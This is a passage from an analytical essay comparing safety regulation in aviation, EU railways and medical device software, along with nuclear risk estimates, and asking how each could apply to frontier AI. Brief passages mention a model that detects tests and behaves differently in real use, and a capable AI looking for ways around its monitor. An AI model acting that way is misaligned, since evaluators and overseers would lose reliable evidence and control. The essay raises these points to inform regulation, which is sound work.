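A stricter software level would probably not have prevented the MAX crashes, because the software did what Boeing had specified. Classifying the hazard as catastrophic would have ruled out relying on a single sensor, however rarely it failed. Any rule that grades hazards by severity has this weakness, because its requirements depend on the grade assigned. The crashes also weaken the claim that certified software has never caused a crash, which is true of the MAX only if a faulty specification does not count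 as a software failure.

In December 2018, before the second crash, FAA analysts calculated that the fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency had already reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later. If the FAA had been required to publish it immediately, airlines and foreign regulators could have judged for themselves whether the aircraft should keep flying.

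Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time they show a high angle of attack, and never to push the nose down with more force than pilots can counter by pulling back. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make applicants document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly. The FAA's 2024 circular asks makers to verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can respond in time, with simulator or flight tests in complex cases. Makers must also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. These changes are useful, but the analysis may still treat a pilot response as certain once a maker has shown that it is reasonable.

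The FAA's 2024 regulation originated before the MAX entered service. A working group recommended its main provisions in 2010, and the safety board recommendations listed in *System Safety Assessments* date from 1999, 2002 and 2014. The regulation's limits on hidden failures would not have corrected Boeing's classification of MCAS.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning makes the existing software standard hard to apply. Under DO-178C, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. In a neural network, millions of numbers learned from data produce the behaviour, and no particular number corresponds to a requirement. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the network will respond to a new input. This is a greater difficulty than a lack of determinism, to which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) partly attributes the problem, because a network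 that has stopped learning can give the same answer to the same input every time. The FAA accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal for AI in aviation in November 2025. In EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the agency describes the evidence it wants. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, test the system in normal and abnormal cases, and monitor it in service. The paper gives no failure rate for a machine-learning component, but EASA insists that AI must not lower safety expectations, so the existing limits for the whole aircraft presumably still apply.

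EASA told the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway* that its proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function can be, and that it bars safety-related systems from continuing to learn in operation. A second proposal will connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance that covers more advanced automation, including operations with no human present.

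Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are drafting an industry standard that takes a similar approach. According to slides on the draft (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the first edition covers only systems that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It goes no higher than level C, so developers could not use it for functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The two bodies were aiming to finish it in December 2026.

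The FAA has moved more slowly on general rules. In 2024 it planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early, according to Urban Air Mobility News. Industry panelists said the agency prefers to learn from one application at a time, Autonomy Global reported in *Certifying the Future*. On 28 September 2026, the FAA listed no draft aircraft certification policies open for comment. A case-by-case approach lets officials match the evidence they require to the danger, but it gives developers less notice of what they will have to prove.

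EASA's request for complete evidence may be as hard to meet as a very low failure rate. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that the agency wants developers to show that a system has no safety gaps in the conditions it was designed for. One suggested method is to divide those conditions into small cells and check each one. If each condition is divided into ten ranges, three conditions, such as altitude, visibility and the angle of the sun, produce 1,000 cells, and ten conditions produce 10 billion.

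Some researchers have tried to connect machine learning to the old limits. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts from the permitted probability per flight hour and considers how well a model must perform to meet it. The conversion is difficult because developers usually measure errors per image or per decision. Suppose a camera system that looks for runways examines ten images a second and misreads 1 in 1,000. It makes 36 mistakes an hour. If the aircraft reacts only after five misread images in a row, and the mistakes are independent, the hourly probability is about

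36,000 × (1/1,000)⁵ ≈ 4 in 100 billion

which easily meets even the limit for catastrophic failures. But five images taken within half a second look almost the same, so whatever misled the system once will probably mislead it again.

Designers can avoid relying on such a figure by restricting what the machine-learning component can do. For example, a simpler, conventional program could check the component's output and take over if the aircraft leaves a safe range of speeds and angles. The developer would then apply the strictest software level to that program. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review which found that monitoring of this kind, mathematical proof, and limits on a system's design are each insufficient at some levels of danger. Monitoring works best when engineers can define a safe range in advance. They can often do this for an aircraft's speed, but not for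 most of what people ask a general-purpose AI model to do.

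## Railways: comparison with systems already accepted

Railways in the EU can often justify new equipment without estimating how likely it is to fail. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which sets out a "common safety method", allows a railway to follow an accepted standard or show that the equipment is at least as safe as a similar system already in use. The railway has to estimate risk explicitly only for hazards that neither approach covers. An AI company might similarly want to argue that its new model is as safe as its last one.

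The organisation making a change, called the proposer, first judges whether the change is significant. It considers, for example, how novel, complex and reversible the change is and how bad a failure could be. For a significant change, the proposer must list all reasonably foreseeable hazards, show that each is acceptable and have an independent assessor check the work. The assessor may not dictate which approach the proposer uses. The national safety authority may not demand further analysis unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

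Most changes never go through this process. *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025), a document from the EU Agency for Railways, reports that fewer than 5 percent of changes count as significant and that proposers mainly try to show that their change is not significant.

### One signalling change, three routes

Suppose a railway wants to use a computer in place of the electrical relays that control a junction. This equipment, called an interlocking, stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. One hazard is that the computer will show a green signal while another train is in the way.

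The railway could follow a code of practice, such as a published standard for computer-based signalling. The code must be relevant to the hazard, available to assessors and widely recognised in the rail industry. If the railway applies the code fully, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. A railway that departs from the code must show that its alternative is at least as safe.

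The railway could also compare the new interlocking with one already working at another junction. This "reference system" must meet four conditions:

- It has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- It operates under similar conditions.
- Its physical environment is similar.

Suppose the older interlocking controls trains at up to 160 kilometres an hour, while the new one must control them at up to 200 and send them instructions by radio. The railway can rely on the comparison for everything the two systems share. For the higher speed and the radio link, it must find another reference system, follow a code of practice or estimate the risk.

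An explicit estimate may use numbers, words or both. One common tool is a risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity with cells coloured from green to red. Van Veen (2014) points out in *Is it safe enough?* that users choose the values along the grid's edges themselves.

Whatever its form, the estimate must be robust enough that minor changes in its assumptions do not significantly change the safety requirements. Many estimates of AI risk would fail this test. In the earlier example, moving one percentage point of confidence turned a pass into a fail.

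### The design targets added in 2015

For failures of electronic equipment, the railway can use numerical targets that the EU added in 2015. A failure that could lead to an accident with multiple deaths, without anything else failing, should occur no more than once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is no more than once in ten million hours.

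The false green signal belongs in the stricter class because two passenger trains might collide. An interlocking runs continuously, so one that just met the target would fail in this way about once in 114,000 years. A network with 1,000 of them would average about one such failure every 114 years.

The targets do not cover purely mechanical parts or mistakes by drivers and signallers, and no country may use them as targets for its whole railway. The European Commission previously called such figures "risk acceptance criteria", but changed the name to distinguish accepting technical equipment from accepting the railway's overall risk.

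The targets also help trade. A country normally cannot demand stricter ones before recognising equipment accepted elsewhere, so manufacturers do not have to meet a different figure in each country. It can set a stricter target only through a formal national rule that maintains its existing level of safety.

As well as meeting the numerical target, the proposer must control systematic failures through safety and quality processes that are as strict as the target requires, and must record the conditions for fitting the equipment safely into the railway. The *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (Jovicic, 2017) therefore treats the targets as having both quantitative and qualitative requirements.

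A less demanding target is acceptable if a barrier outside the equipment would prevent the accident. Engineers counted such barriers in Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), a study of software that drives trains. A separate protection system already stops trains from speeding. If it failed to act in 1 case in 100, and its failures were independent of the software's, the driving software could cause speeding once in 10 million hours and still meet the strictest target:

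1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The same protection would not help with the false green signal, because it relies on the interlocking to know whether the route is clear.

### Safety integrity levels

Rail engineers use the tolerable failure rate to choose a safety integrity level, which determines how strictly they must develop and check the equipment. CENELEC's European standard *EN 50126-2:2017* allows these levels only for electronic functions.

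| Level | Tolerable rate of dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 4 | From 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | From 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | From 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

Protection against a false green signal therefore needs level 4. The long-used software standard EN 50128 recommends mathematical specification methods at levels 1 and 2, and highly recommends them at levels 3 and 4. Higher levels also require more independence between the people who write the software and those who check it.

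Aviation's software standard warns against converting an assurance level into a failure rate. Rail engineers instead convert a tolerable failure rate, which society can choose, into a level, so they do not need to know how often the software will actually fail. Nobody has shown that a level 4 process produces software that meets the level 4 rate, and testing could not show this, for the same reasons as in aviation. iESM, a handbook on engineering safety management, warns that controlling systematic failures is not enough to make a system safe.

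An AI regulator could use numbers in the same way. It might set a target that a disaster of a certain size should happen less than once in a million years, and use that figure to decide how many independent safeguards and outside reviews to require. The company would have to show that it had taken those precautions, but not that it had achieved the rate.

### French, German and British ways of saying "safe enough"

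European countries had their own principles before the common method, and engineers still use them. CENELEC's *Railway applications*, a technical report on signalling, covers the French and German rules.

The French rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one. Designers can therefore offset one hazard against another. Suppose an old line has an expected three deaths a decade from collisions and two at level crossings. A new design with one expected death from collisions and three at crossings would pass because the total falls from five to four, although people at crossings would be worse off. The EU's comparison route works hazard by hazard, so the railway would have to deal with the crossings separately.

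The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality, sets a fixed limit on the risk to an individual, as the trade magazine Global Railway Review explains. The limit comes from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children aged 5 to 15, which the rule puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system should not add noticeably to that rate. The rule assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and gives each system an equal share of 5 percent of the death rate:

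2/10,000 × 5/100 = 1/100,000 per year

The assumption of 20 systems is a convention, and the death rate is out of date. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 German children of that age now die each year from any cause, so using the current rate would at least halve the limit.

Engineers still have to turn the limit into a failure rate. Suppose a passenger spends 500 hours a year on trains and has a 1 in 100 chance of dying whenever a dangerous failure occurs on the journey. All such failures together may then happen no more than once in 500,000 hours, since

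500 × 1/500,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the cost, time and trouble of removing it. The employer may refuse a precaution only if it can prove that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

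Suppose a railway values preventing a death at £2 million, and better signals would prevent one death over their lifetime. If the signals cost £3 million, the cost would exceed the benefit, but probably not grossly, so the railway should install them. If they cost £200 million, the railway could refuse. The courts have set no fixed ratio of cost to benefit. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2026), a letter from Britain's Office of Rail and Road, reports that the industry has improved its guidance and tools for such decisions since a review in 2025.

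The three principles can give different results. Suppose a new system reduces a passenger's yearly risk of death from 20 to 15 in a million, and any further improvement would be prohibitively expensive. The system passes the French and British tests but fails the German one, whose limit is 10 in a million. If the risk instead falls from 2 to 1 in a million, but a £10,000 repair could halve it again, the system passes the French and German tests but probably fails the British one.

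The German calculation is impossible when nobody can estimate the probability. The French rule still works if engineers can show that the new system is better in every relevant respect. The British duty can become stricter, because an employer who does not know the size of a risk will struggle to prove that a precaution costs too much. In practice, British inspectors usually start by asking whether the employer follows recognised good practice, but there may not be any for a new technology.

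### What a comparison has to rest on

A railway that follows a code of practice does not have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, although the people who wrote the code had to judge what was safe enough. Comparing a new system with one already accepted also avoids this estimate, but it requires a safety record for the accepted system.

That record can be weaker than the evidence needed to meet a numerical target. Suppose 500 interlockings of one type have worked for 20 years without a dangerous failure. Their combined 88 million or so hours of operation support, with 95 percent confidence, a rate below about one dangerous failure per 29 million hours. That upper limit is roughly 34 times the strictest design target. A regulator can still reasonably accept a similar interlocking, because the public has lived with the old ones for two decades and knows what to expect from them.

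Repeated comparisons can let safety decline. If each new generation of a system is 10 percent more dangerous than the one before, the difference may never show up in accident records, but the tenth new generation will be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. To guard against this, EU rules require that the reference system still qualify for approval and that proposers consider recent minor changes together when they judge whether a new one is significant.

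### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The EU will probably keep the three routes after its current review. Michiels and Spanhoff propose no change to the assessment process, although they find that the industry still struggles to apply it after 20 years of EU legislation. They want clearer guidance on which changes are significant, but they advise against numerical thresholds, which people might misinterpret or misapply. They also suggest requiring that no single fault in a system can cause a major accident. A European association of railway companies complained to them that assessors often check whether a proposer followed the method but say too little about the risks identified. AI auditors could make the same mistake.

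Member states discussed a draft mandate for the revision on 24 June 2026, according to the Swedish Transport Agency's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026). One country feared that a "harmonised process" would force every railway to assess risk in the same way. The Commission replied that it wanted to harmonise only the basic principles.

Britain kept the method and its design targets after leaving the EU, as ORR explains in its guidance. In its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), ORR, the regulator, commits to applying existing safety rules to AI on the railway instead of writing new ones. It plans to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how the method applies to AI, according to *Impact of ROGS*, its page on reviews of Britain's rail safety regulations.

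### Whether an earlier AI model could be the reference

If the railway rules applied to AI, a company could justify a new model by showing that it is as safe as one released a year ago only if the older model had a record of acceptable safety. A year of heavy use may provide that record for common harms such as fraud, but a year without a catastrophe is very little evidence about catastrophes, because rare disasters are unlikely to occur in so short a time. In most countries, no regulator has approved the older model, so nobody can say that it would "still qualify" for approval.

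New abilities are a greater obstacle. Suppose the new model can carry out a whole cyberattack, while the older one could find flaws in software but not complete an attack. Under the railway approach, the company would have to treat this as a deviation, like the radio link at the junction, and justify it separately. It could not point to another model that had the ability and a long safe record, and it would find few recognised codes of practice. It would therefore have to estimate the risk explicitly, which the comparison was supposed to avoid.

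The conditions of use may also have changed. The older model might have answered one question at a time, while the new one works unsupervised for days with access to email and bank accounts. And attackers learn from experience, so even an unchanged model can become more dangerous.

Comparison works better for hazards where nothing relevant has changed. If two models have equally little knowledge of nerve agents, the same safeguards and the same users, the older model's record is useful evidence about the newer one. But the company would need more than chemistry tests to show that nothing relevant has changed. A model with no more knowledge of chemistry but much better planning ability might give a novice more help, and a model that can detect tests might get the same scores but behave differently in real use.

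A regulator could learn more from a trial in which some people attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task with the older model and others use the newer one. Analysts can often measure the difference between the two models more reliably than the total risk, as in the earlier ransomware example. If the trial is large enough to rule out a meaningful increase in help, the regulator can reasonably extend its decision about the older model to the newer one, at least for that hazard. If the newer model helps more, the regulator still has to decide whether the extra risk is acceptable.

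To prevent a gradual decline in safety, the regulator should compare each new model with an independently assessed one, not just with its immediate predecessor. It should also decide for itself which changes are significant, since AI companies would have the same incentive as railways to describe every change as minor. Even then, comparison would mostly save work on routine updates, because a model with dangerous new abilities would still need its own safety argument.

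## Medical devices: ranking software risks by severity

A railway with no code to follow and no similar system to point to must estimate the risk, but makers of medical devices who cannot estimate a probability can judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. They do this mostly for software. Severity is a good guide to how carefully a company should develop and check a program, but it does not reliably show whether the program is safe enough to sell.

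### From hazard to harm

ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, divides an accident into stages. As ISO (2019) defines them, a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, and harm is the resulting injury or damage. Many manufacturers split the probability of harm in the same way:

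probability of harm = P₁ × P₂

Here P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), a guide to applying the standard, illustrates P₁ with an insulated wire in an electrical device. The hazardous situation arises if the insulation cracks and exposes the wire, the user switches the device on, the wire carries 220 volts, and the user opens the protective cover. If these events are independent, P₁ is the product of their probabilities. P₂ depends on whether the user touches the wire and how the shock affects them. Engineers usually know more about P₁ and doctors about P₂, so each group can estimate the part it understands.

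ISO sets no acceptable level of risk. Each manufacturer writes its own criteria, and ISO advises doing so before assessing the risk, so that the results cannot influence the criteria.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

Engineers can measure how often insulation cracks as it ages, but software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic. In one of ISO's examples, a program's designers never decided what should happen when its database is full, so the program may overwrite old data with new. Every device whose database fills up can fail this way.

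According to ISO, manufacturers struggle to estimate the probability of systematic failures because measuring their frequency takes extensive data and experts have not agreed on how to calculate it. ISO therefore advises manufacturers to concentrate on preventing such failures. When they cannot estimate the probability of harm, they can base their criteria for acceptable risk on severity alone. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical device software* (2009) goes further, advising manufacturers to judge most risks from software errors by severity alone.

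The IEC also points out that software is not itself a hazard, but it can lead to harm, for example by making a pump deliver too much of a drug. Much of the analyst's work is therefore to find points where something could interrupt the chain of events. The IEC recommends simple hardware safety mechanisms, such as a valve that limits the flow regardless of the program's commands, so that safety depends less on the software.

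### The assumption of certain failure

The IEC had already set a stricter rule in IEC 62304, its standard for developing medical software. Under the 2006 edition, if a hazard could result from software not behaving as specified, the manufacturer had to assume a 100 percent probability of that failure. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, calls this requirement "highly problematic". In a reply the institute quotes, Georg Heidenreich of the German standards committee for medicine, who had followed the international discussions, explained that the assumption was only for assigning a safety class, not for deciding whether a risk was acceptable.

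A 2015 amendment made that restriction explicit, though the Johner Institute reports that some auditors still apply the old sentence more broadly. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) defines three classes that, like aviation's assurance levels, determine how strictly the manufacturer must work.

| Class | Worst case, after counting safeguards outside the software | Examples of required work |
|---|---|---|
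| A | The software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the remaining risk is acceptable | Test the whole program against its requirements and list known defects |
| B | The risk is unacceptable, but the possible injury is not serious | Also divide the program into units and verify them |
| C | The risk is unacceptable and could involve death or serious injury | Also document a detailed design for each unit |

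An outside safeguard can be hardware, an independent program or a healthcare procedure. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the manufacturer still has to judge how likely the safeguard is to fail and how likely the patient is to suffer harm. Assuming that the software will fail removes only one probability from the analysis, though it is usually the hardest to estimate.

### A program that displays the wrong medication

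The Johner Institute illustrates its objection with a program that displays the wrong medication. Suppose, to add some invented figures, that a nurse overlooks 1 in 10 such errors and that 1 in 20 patients who receive the wrong drug suffer serious harm. If the program always fails, the probability of serious harm is

1 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1 in 200 per prescription

A manufacturer that accepts no more than 1 in 10,000 could not sell the program, however carefully its engineers had written it, because a carelessly written program would get the same figure. For this reason, the Johner Institute says the assumption would make the risk of standalone software (a program that is itself the medical device) unacceptable in most cases.

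It would let manufacturers estimate the failure probability instead. It suggests an estimate of at most 1 failure in 100 uses for a new program if the developers follow good practice and their tests exercise nearly all of the relevant code. The table shows the effect of that estimate, and of a pharmacist who independently checks each prescription and catches 99 of every 100 remaining errors.

| | Program always fails | Program fails in 1 of 100 uses |
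|---|---|---|
| No pharmacist's check | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Pharmacist's check | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 million |

The risk exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000 only if the program is certain to fail and there is no check. The check lowers the calculated risk as much as the Johner Institute's estimate does, and nobody has to know how often the program fails. The hospital can measure how well the check works by planting harmless errors and counting how many the pharmacist finds. But the pharmacist must work from the doctor's original order, because a second person reading the same wrong screen would catch very little.

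The IEC accepts healthcare procedures as safeguards, so the Johner Institute is too pessimistic when it maintains that outside safeguards do not work for standalone software. But the manufacturer cannot make a busy hospital carry out a check, and a nurse who has seen the program get thousands of prescriptions right may become less careful.

A failure rate of 1 in 100 is at least modest enough to test. About 300 representative uses without a failure would support it with 95 percent confidence, though a rare combination of drugs may still trigger a mistake that none of them reveals. The IEC adopted the assumption of certain failure as a cautious convention and does not expect every program to fail every time. The Johner Institute's further argument, that a single successful test refutes the assumption, therefore misses the point.

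Outside safeguards can also have too much influence on the class. The program belongs in class C without the pharmacist's check, but the check lowers the risk to 1 in 20,000, which this manufacturer accepts, so the program drops straight to class A. If the hospital later abandons the check, its patients will depend on a program developed under the lightest requirements. A stricter manufacturer, with a limit of 1 in 100,000, would have kept it in class C. Before the amendment, manufacturers could use outside hardware to lower a program from C to B or from B to A, according to LDRA, a maker of software-testing tools.

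### How the FDA treats software failure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the assumption of certain failure more widely than the IEC now does. Its guidance for companies seeking permission to sell a device, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), warns that unrealistically low probabilities can lead to inappropriate safeguards. It advises companies in some cases to identify dangerous failures instead of estimating their probability, and to set the probability of software failure to 1. This advice is not binding, but it applies to the risk assessment itself as well as the choice of a class.

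The FDA still leaves companies a way to sell standalone software. A company can add safeguards, and if the remaining risk is unacceptable by its own criteria and can't be reduced further, it can try to show that the benefits outweigh the risk. That argument suits medicine because the patient who bears the risk usually also receives the benefit, but it is harder to make for a technology that endangers people who never chose to use it.

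The FDA decides how much evidence it needs from the severity of the harm a device could cause, before counting any safeguards. It asks for more documentation, including a detailed software design, if a failure could create a "probable" risk of death or serious injury. The pharmacist's check could therefore lower the program's IEC class but not its FDA documentation level. The FDA's approach seems wiser because the amount of evidence does not depend on a safeguard that the hospital might drop.

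The FDA adds that "probable" excludes "purely hypothetical risks". Under this definition, even a one-in-a-thousand danger could count as probable. Without this exclusion, a company would have to prepare for any disaster a reviewer could imagine. But applying it requires a rough judgement of probability, so the FDA's severity ranking still depends partly on one.

### Why exploitability replaces probability for cyberattacks

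Quality Digest's *Software Risk Management Under ISO 14971* (2026) gives an example of a flaw that can cause harm by accident or through an attack. Two operations in a program sometimes happen in the wrong order, causing a dangerous failure once in 10,000 runs. An attacker who learns to force the wrong order can cause the failure at will, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 applies only to accidental failures.

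For this reason, manufacturers rate security flaws by exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use them. According to Censinet, a healthcare security company, the FDA wants manufacturers to assess exploitability instead of emphasising the probability of an attack. A common scoring system considers, among other things, whether the attacker needs physical access to the device, a password or an unwitting action by the user. An analyst can check each of these by examining the device, but can't learn from it how many people want to attack it.

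An exploitability score does not measure how likely an attack is, since an easily exploited flaw may never hurt anyone if no attacker is interested in it. In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA treats the exploitation of known flaws as a reasonably foreseeable failure, which avoids guessing at attackers' motives. The FDA also keeps security assessments separate from the safety assessments that follow ISO 14971, because the possible harms and the factors to consider may differ. If an attack could injure a patient, however, both assessments should cover that risk.

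The 2026 guidance applies the same security objectives to devices that contain AI as to other devices. NSF, a certification and consulting organisation, found no change in the FDA's core expectations for cybersecurity. For machine learning, the FDA asks what data the company used to train the model, how it dealt with bias and limitations, and how it tells users about them. The company can answer these questions without estimating a probability of failure. Since the end of 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without a new application. A company could use such a plan to retrain a model that detects tumours, as long as it can describe the changes in advance. Developers of frontier models often cannot describe the changes in advance, because they learn what a new model can do only after training it.

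### What severity-only ranking would mean for frontier AI

A medical device has a stated purpose, which limits the harm it can do. The main danger from a thermometer, for example, is a wrong reading. A general-purpose AI model has no such limit, and people can imagine it contributing to thousands of deaths through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control. If a regulator assumed that failure was certain and considered only the worst imaginable harm, it would put a model that struggles with school chemistry in the same class as one that can plan an experiment.

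The regulator could exclude purely hypothetical risks, as the FDA does, but this would hide the disagreement about which AI risks are hypothetical without settling it. Someone who considers loss of control science fiction would exclude it, while Tegmark, who puts its probability at about 90 percent, would rank it first.

Measured ability is a better filter. A regulator could ask how much harm a model could do in the worst use its abilities allow. Capability thresholds already work roughly like this. They separate weak models from strong ones but do not distinguish between leading models that have all crossed the same threshold.

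The same model can pose different risks in different uses, depending on the safeguards around it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments from its bank account. If the bank limits the agent to $1,000 a day and somebody checks the account every week, the agent can lose at most $7,000 before anyone notices. Without the limit, it could empty the account. We can tell that the limit makes the arrangement safer without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes.

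A regulator could apply the same reasoning to catastrophic misuse. It would assume that the model's training to refuse dangerous requests has failed, then ask what else would stop the user. The company might check customers' identities, or a separate system might block dangerous answers. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can run a copy without those safeguards. A model with published weights would therefore receive a more severe rating than an equally capable model protected by those safeguards.

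Rating exploitability would help compare safeguards. A company could report how much time, skill and access its testers needed to get dangerous help from the model. A safeguard that fails against a sentence copied from the internet is weaker than one that withstands specialists for three months. These measurements would be more informative than xAI's limit on the share of restricted queries that its model answers. But the rating could become outdated as soon as somebody published the specialists' method.

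How a regulator treats the top class matters as much as which products it puts there. In medicine, class C software requires more work from the manufacturer, who can still sell the product. An AI regulator could likewise require outside review and independent safeguards for every model in the top class. If it banned every model whose worst case was unacceptable, it would repeat the broad reading of the 2006 rule, and a company would gain nothing by making its model more reliable.

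Loss of control is the hardest case for this approach because a capable AI system, unlike a faulty prescription program checked by a pharmacist, might look for ways around its monitor. The company would have to test the safeguard against a model that is trying to defeat it, and a weaker model's failure would be little evidence that the safeguard could stop a stronger one.

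## How accurate numerical and verbal risk ratings have been

Regulators who rank products by severity do so partly because they distrust estimates of probability. Researchers have tested whether that distrust is justified by comparing risk estimates with later events or with other estimates of the same risk. Numerical estimates are clearly informative about events that happen often or soon, but their record on rare disasters is much worse. Verbal ratings also have faults, and mistakes in them are harder to find.

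### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

After three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, critics complained that risk assessments had predicted far fewer such accidents than had occurred. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), collects several published figures for the observed rate of core damage. Most are calculated by dividing the number of accidents by the reactors' combined years of operation, and the result depends heavily on what the analyst counts.

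| What the analyst counts | Accidents | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima only, among boiling-water reactors with similar containments | 3 | 1 in 630 |
| All core damage at reactors that ever supplied a power grid | 11 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The same, without the doubtful cases | 6 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Only accidents at the top of the international severity scale | 4 | 1 in 3,600 |
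| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 5,000 |

By comparison, recent assessments of American boiling-water reactors predicted accident rates between 1 in 12,500 and 1 in 250,000 per reactor-year. If every reactor in the world had the highest of these rates, there would be 1.2 accidents on average in 15,000 reactor-years, roughly the world's total when these analysts wrote. The chance of three or more would be about 12 percent, so three accidents would not be strong evidence that the predicted rates were too low. The chance of six or more would be about 0.15 percent.

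Most of the difference between counting three accidents and counting six comes from Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled three reactors. Treating them as three independent accidents exaggerates the evidence. But the choice of count matters less for lower predicted rates. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of even three accidents would be only about 1 in 2,000.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight accidents in just over 15,000 reactor-years, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. He concluded that this record rules out the industry's predictions with very high confidence, even if safety has improved over time and varies between regions. This is strong evidence against very low figures for the world's reactors, but weaker evidence about a particular American plant. American reactors had the accident at Three Mile Island, but they had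 run for only about 4,000 reactor-years by then. At a rate of 1 in 12,500 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident over that period would be about 27 percent.

### Why reactor estimates may be too low

Downer and Ramana (2020) argue in *Empires built on sand* that people trust estimates of reactor reliability because they trust engineers, although these estimates lack what usually makes engineering figures trustworthy. Engineers normally learn how reliable a machine is by counting its failures. No type of reactor runs long enough for them to do that, so analysts infer its reliability from models of how its parts and operators will behave. The lower the claimed failure rate, the closer to perfect those models have to be.

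Their main example is the AP1000, an American reactor design whose maker, Westinghouse, calculated that its core would melt once in 2.4 million reactor-years. The emergency cooling system relies on gravity and convection instead of pumps. That removes some familiar causes of failure, but the industry had decades of experience with pumps and much less with the new system. As with safety cases, a small chance that the argument is wrong can add more to the estimated risk than the calculated rate does. If an engineer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the real rate is 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the overall estimate rises to about 1 in 700,000, more than three times Westinghouse's figure.

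Downer and Ramana add that the ignorance that makes an estimate unreliable can also make the design unsafe, because engineers cannot protect a plant against a failure they don't know about. This is true, but ignorance affects the estimate more than the plant, because a calculation cannot include an accident that nobody foresaw, while a thick containment building can still limit the harm from one.

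The usual reply is that past accidents are a poor guide because they led to changes. Siu and colleagues point out that dividing the number of accidents by years of reactor operation treats all reactors as identical and unchanging, although owners altered their plants after Three Mile Island and in response to risk assessments. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* makes the same argument for the industry. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core-damage accidents in more than 19,000 reactor-years, and also puts the real risk significantly below that ratio.

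The reply is a good reason not to use the historical rate as a forecast, but it does not show that the predictions are right. Siu and colleagues note that the calculated risk of American plants has fallen since the 1990s, but a fall in calculated risk cannot show that the calculations are accurate. There is little evidence from accidents. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found that the industry had learned little or nothing from past accidents, depending on which database they used. In the ten years after Fukushima, the world's reactors ran for about 4,400 reactor-years without another core melt. If the rate had stayed at Rose and Sweeting's estimate, the chance of this happening would still have been about 30 percent.

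The changes also show what earlier assessments had left out. The Reactor Safety Study gave only brief attention to the 1975 fire that disabled safety equipment at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Analysts later modeled fires in detail. Around 1990, a French study found that the risk while a reactor is shut down can be comparable to the risk at full power, and the NRC then commissioned its own studies of shutdown risk.

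Estimates for parts of a plant have been much more accurate. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates analysts assumed for components generally agreed with operating records. The NRC also compared predictions with records for five types of whole safety systems. They agreed reasonably well for four types, and the fifth had too little data to judge. Experts who guessed how often accidents would begin, for example with a loss of power, guessed too high. The analysts struggled instead to combine these figures and to find every way a disaster could happen.

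### One chemical plant, several answers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested risk assessment by having several teams assess the same plant. In the first exercise, at the end of the 1980s, eleven teams assessed an ammonia facility, and their results differed by orders of magnitude.

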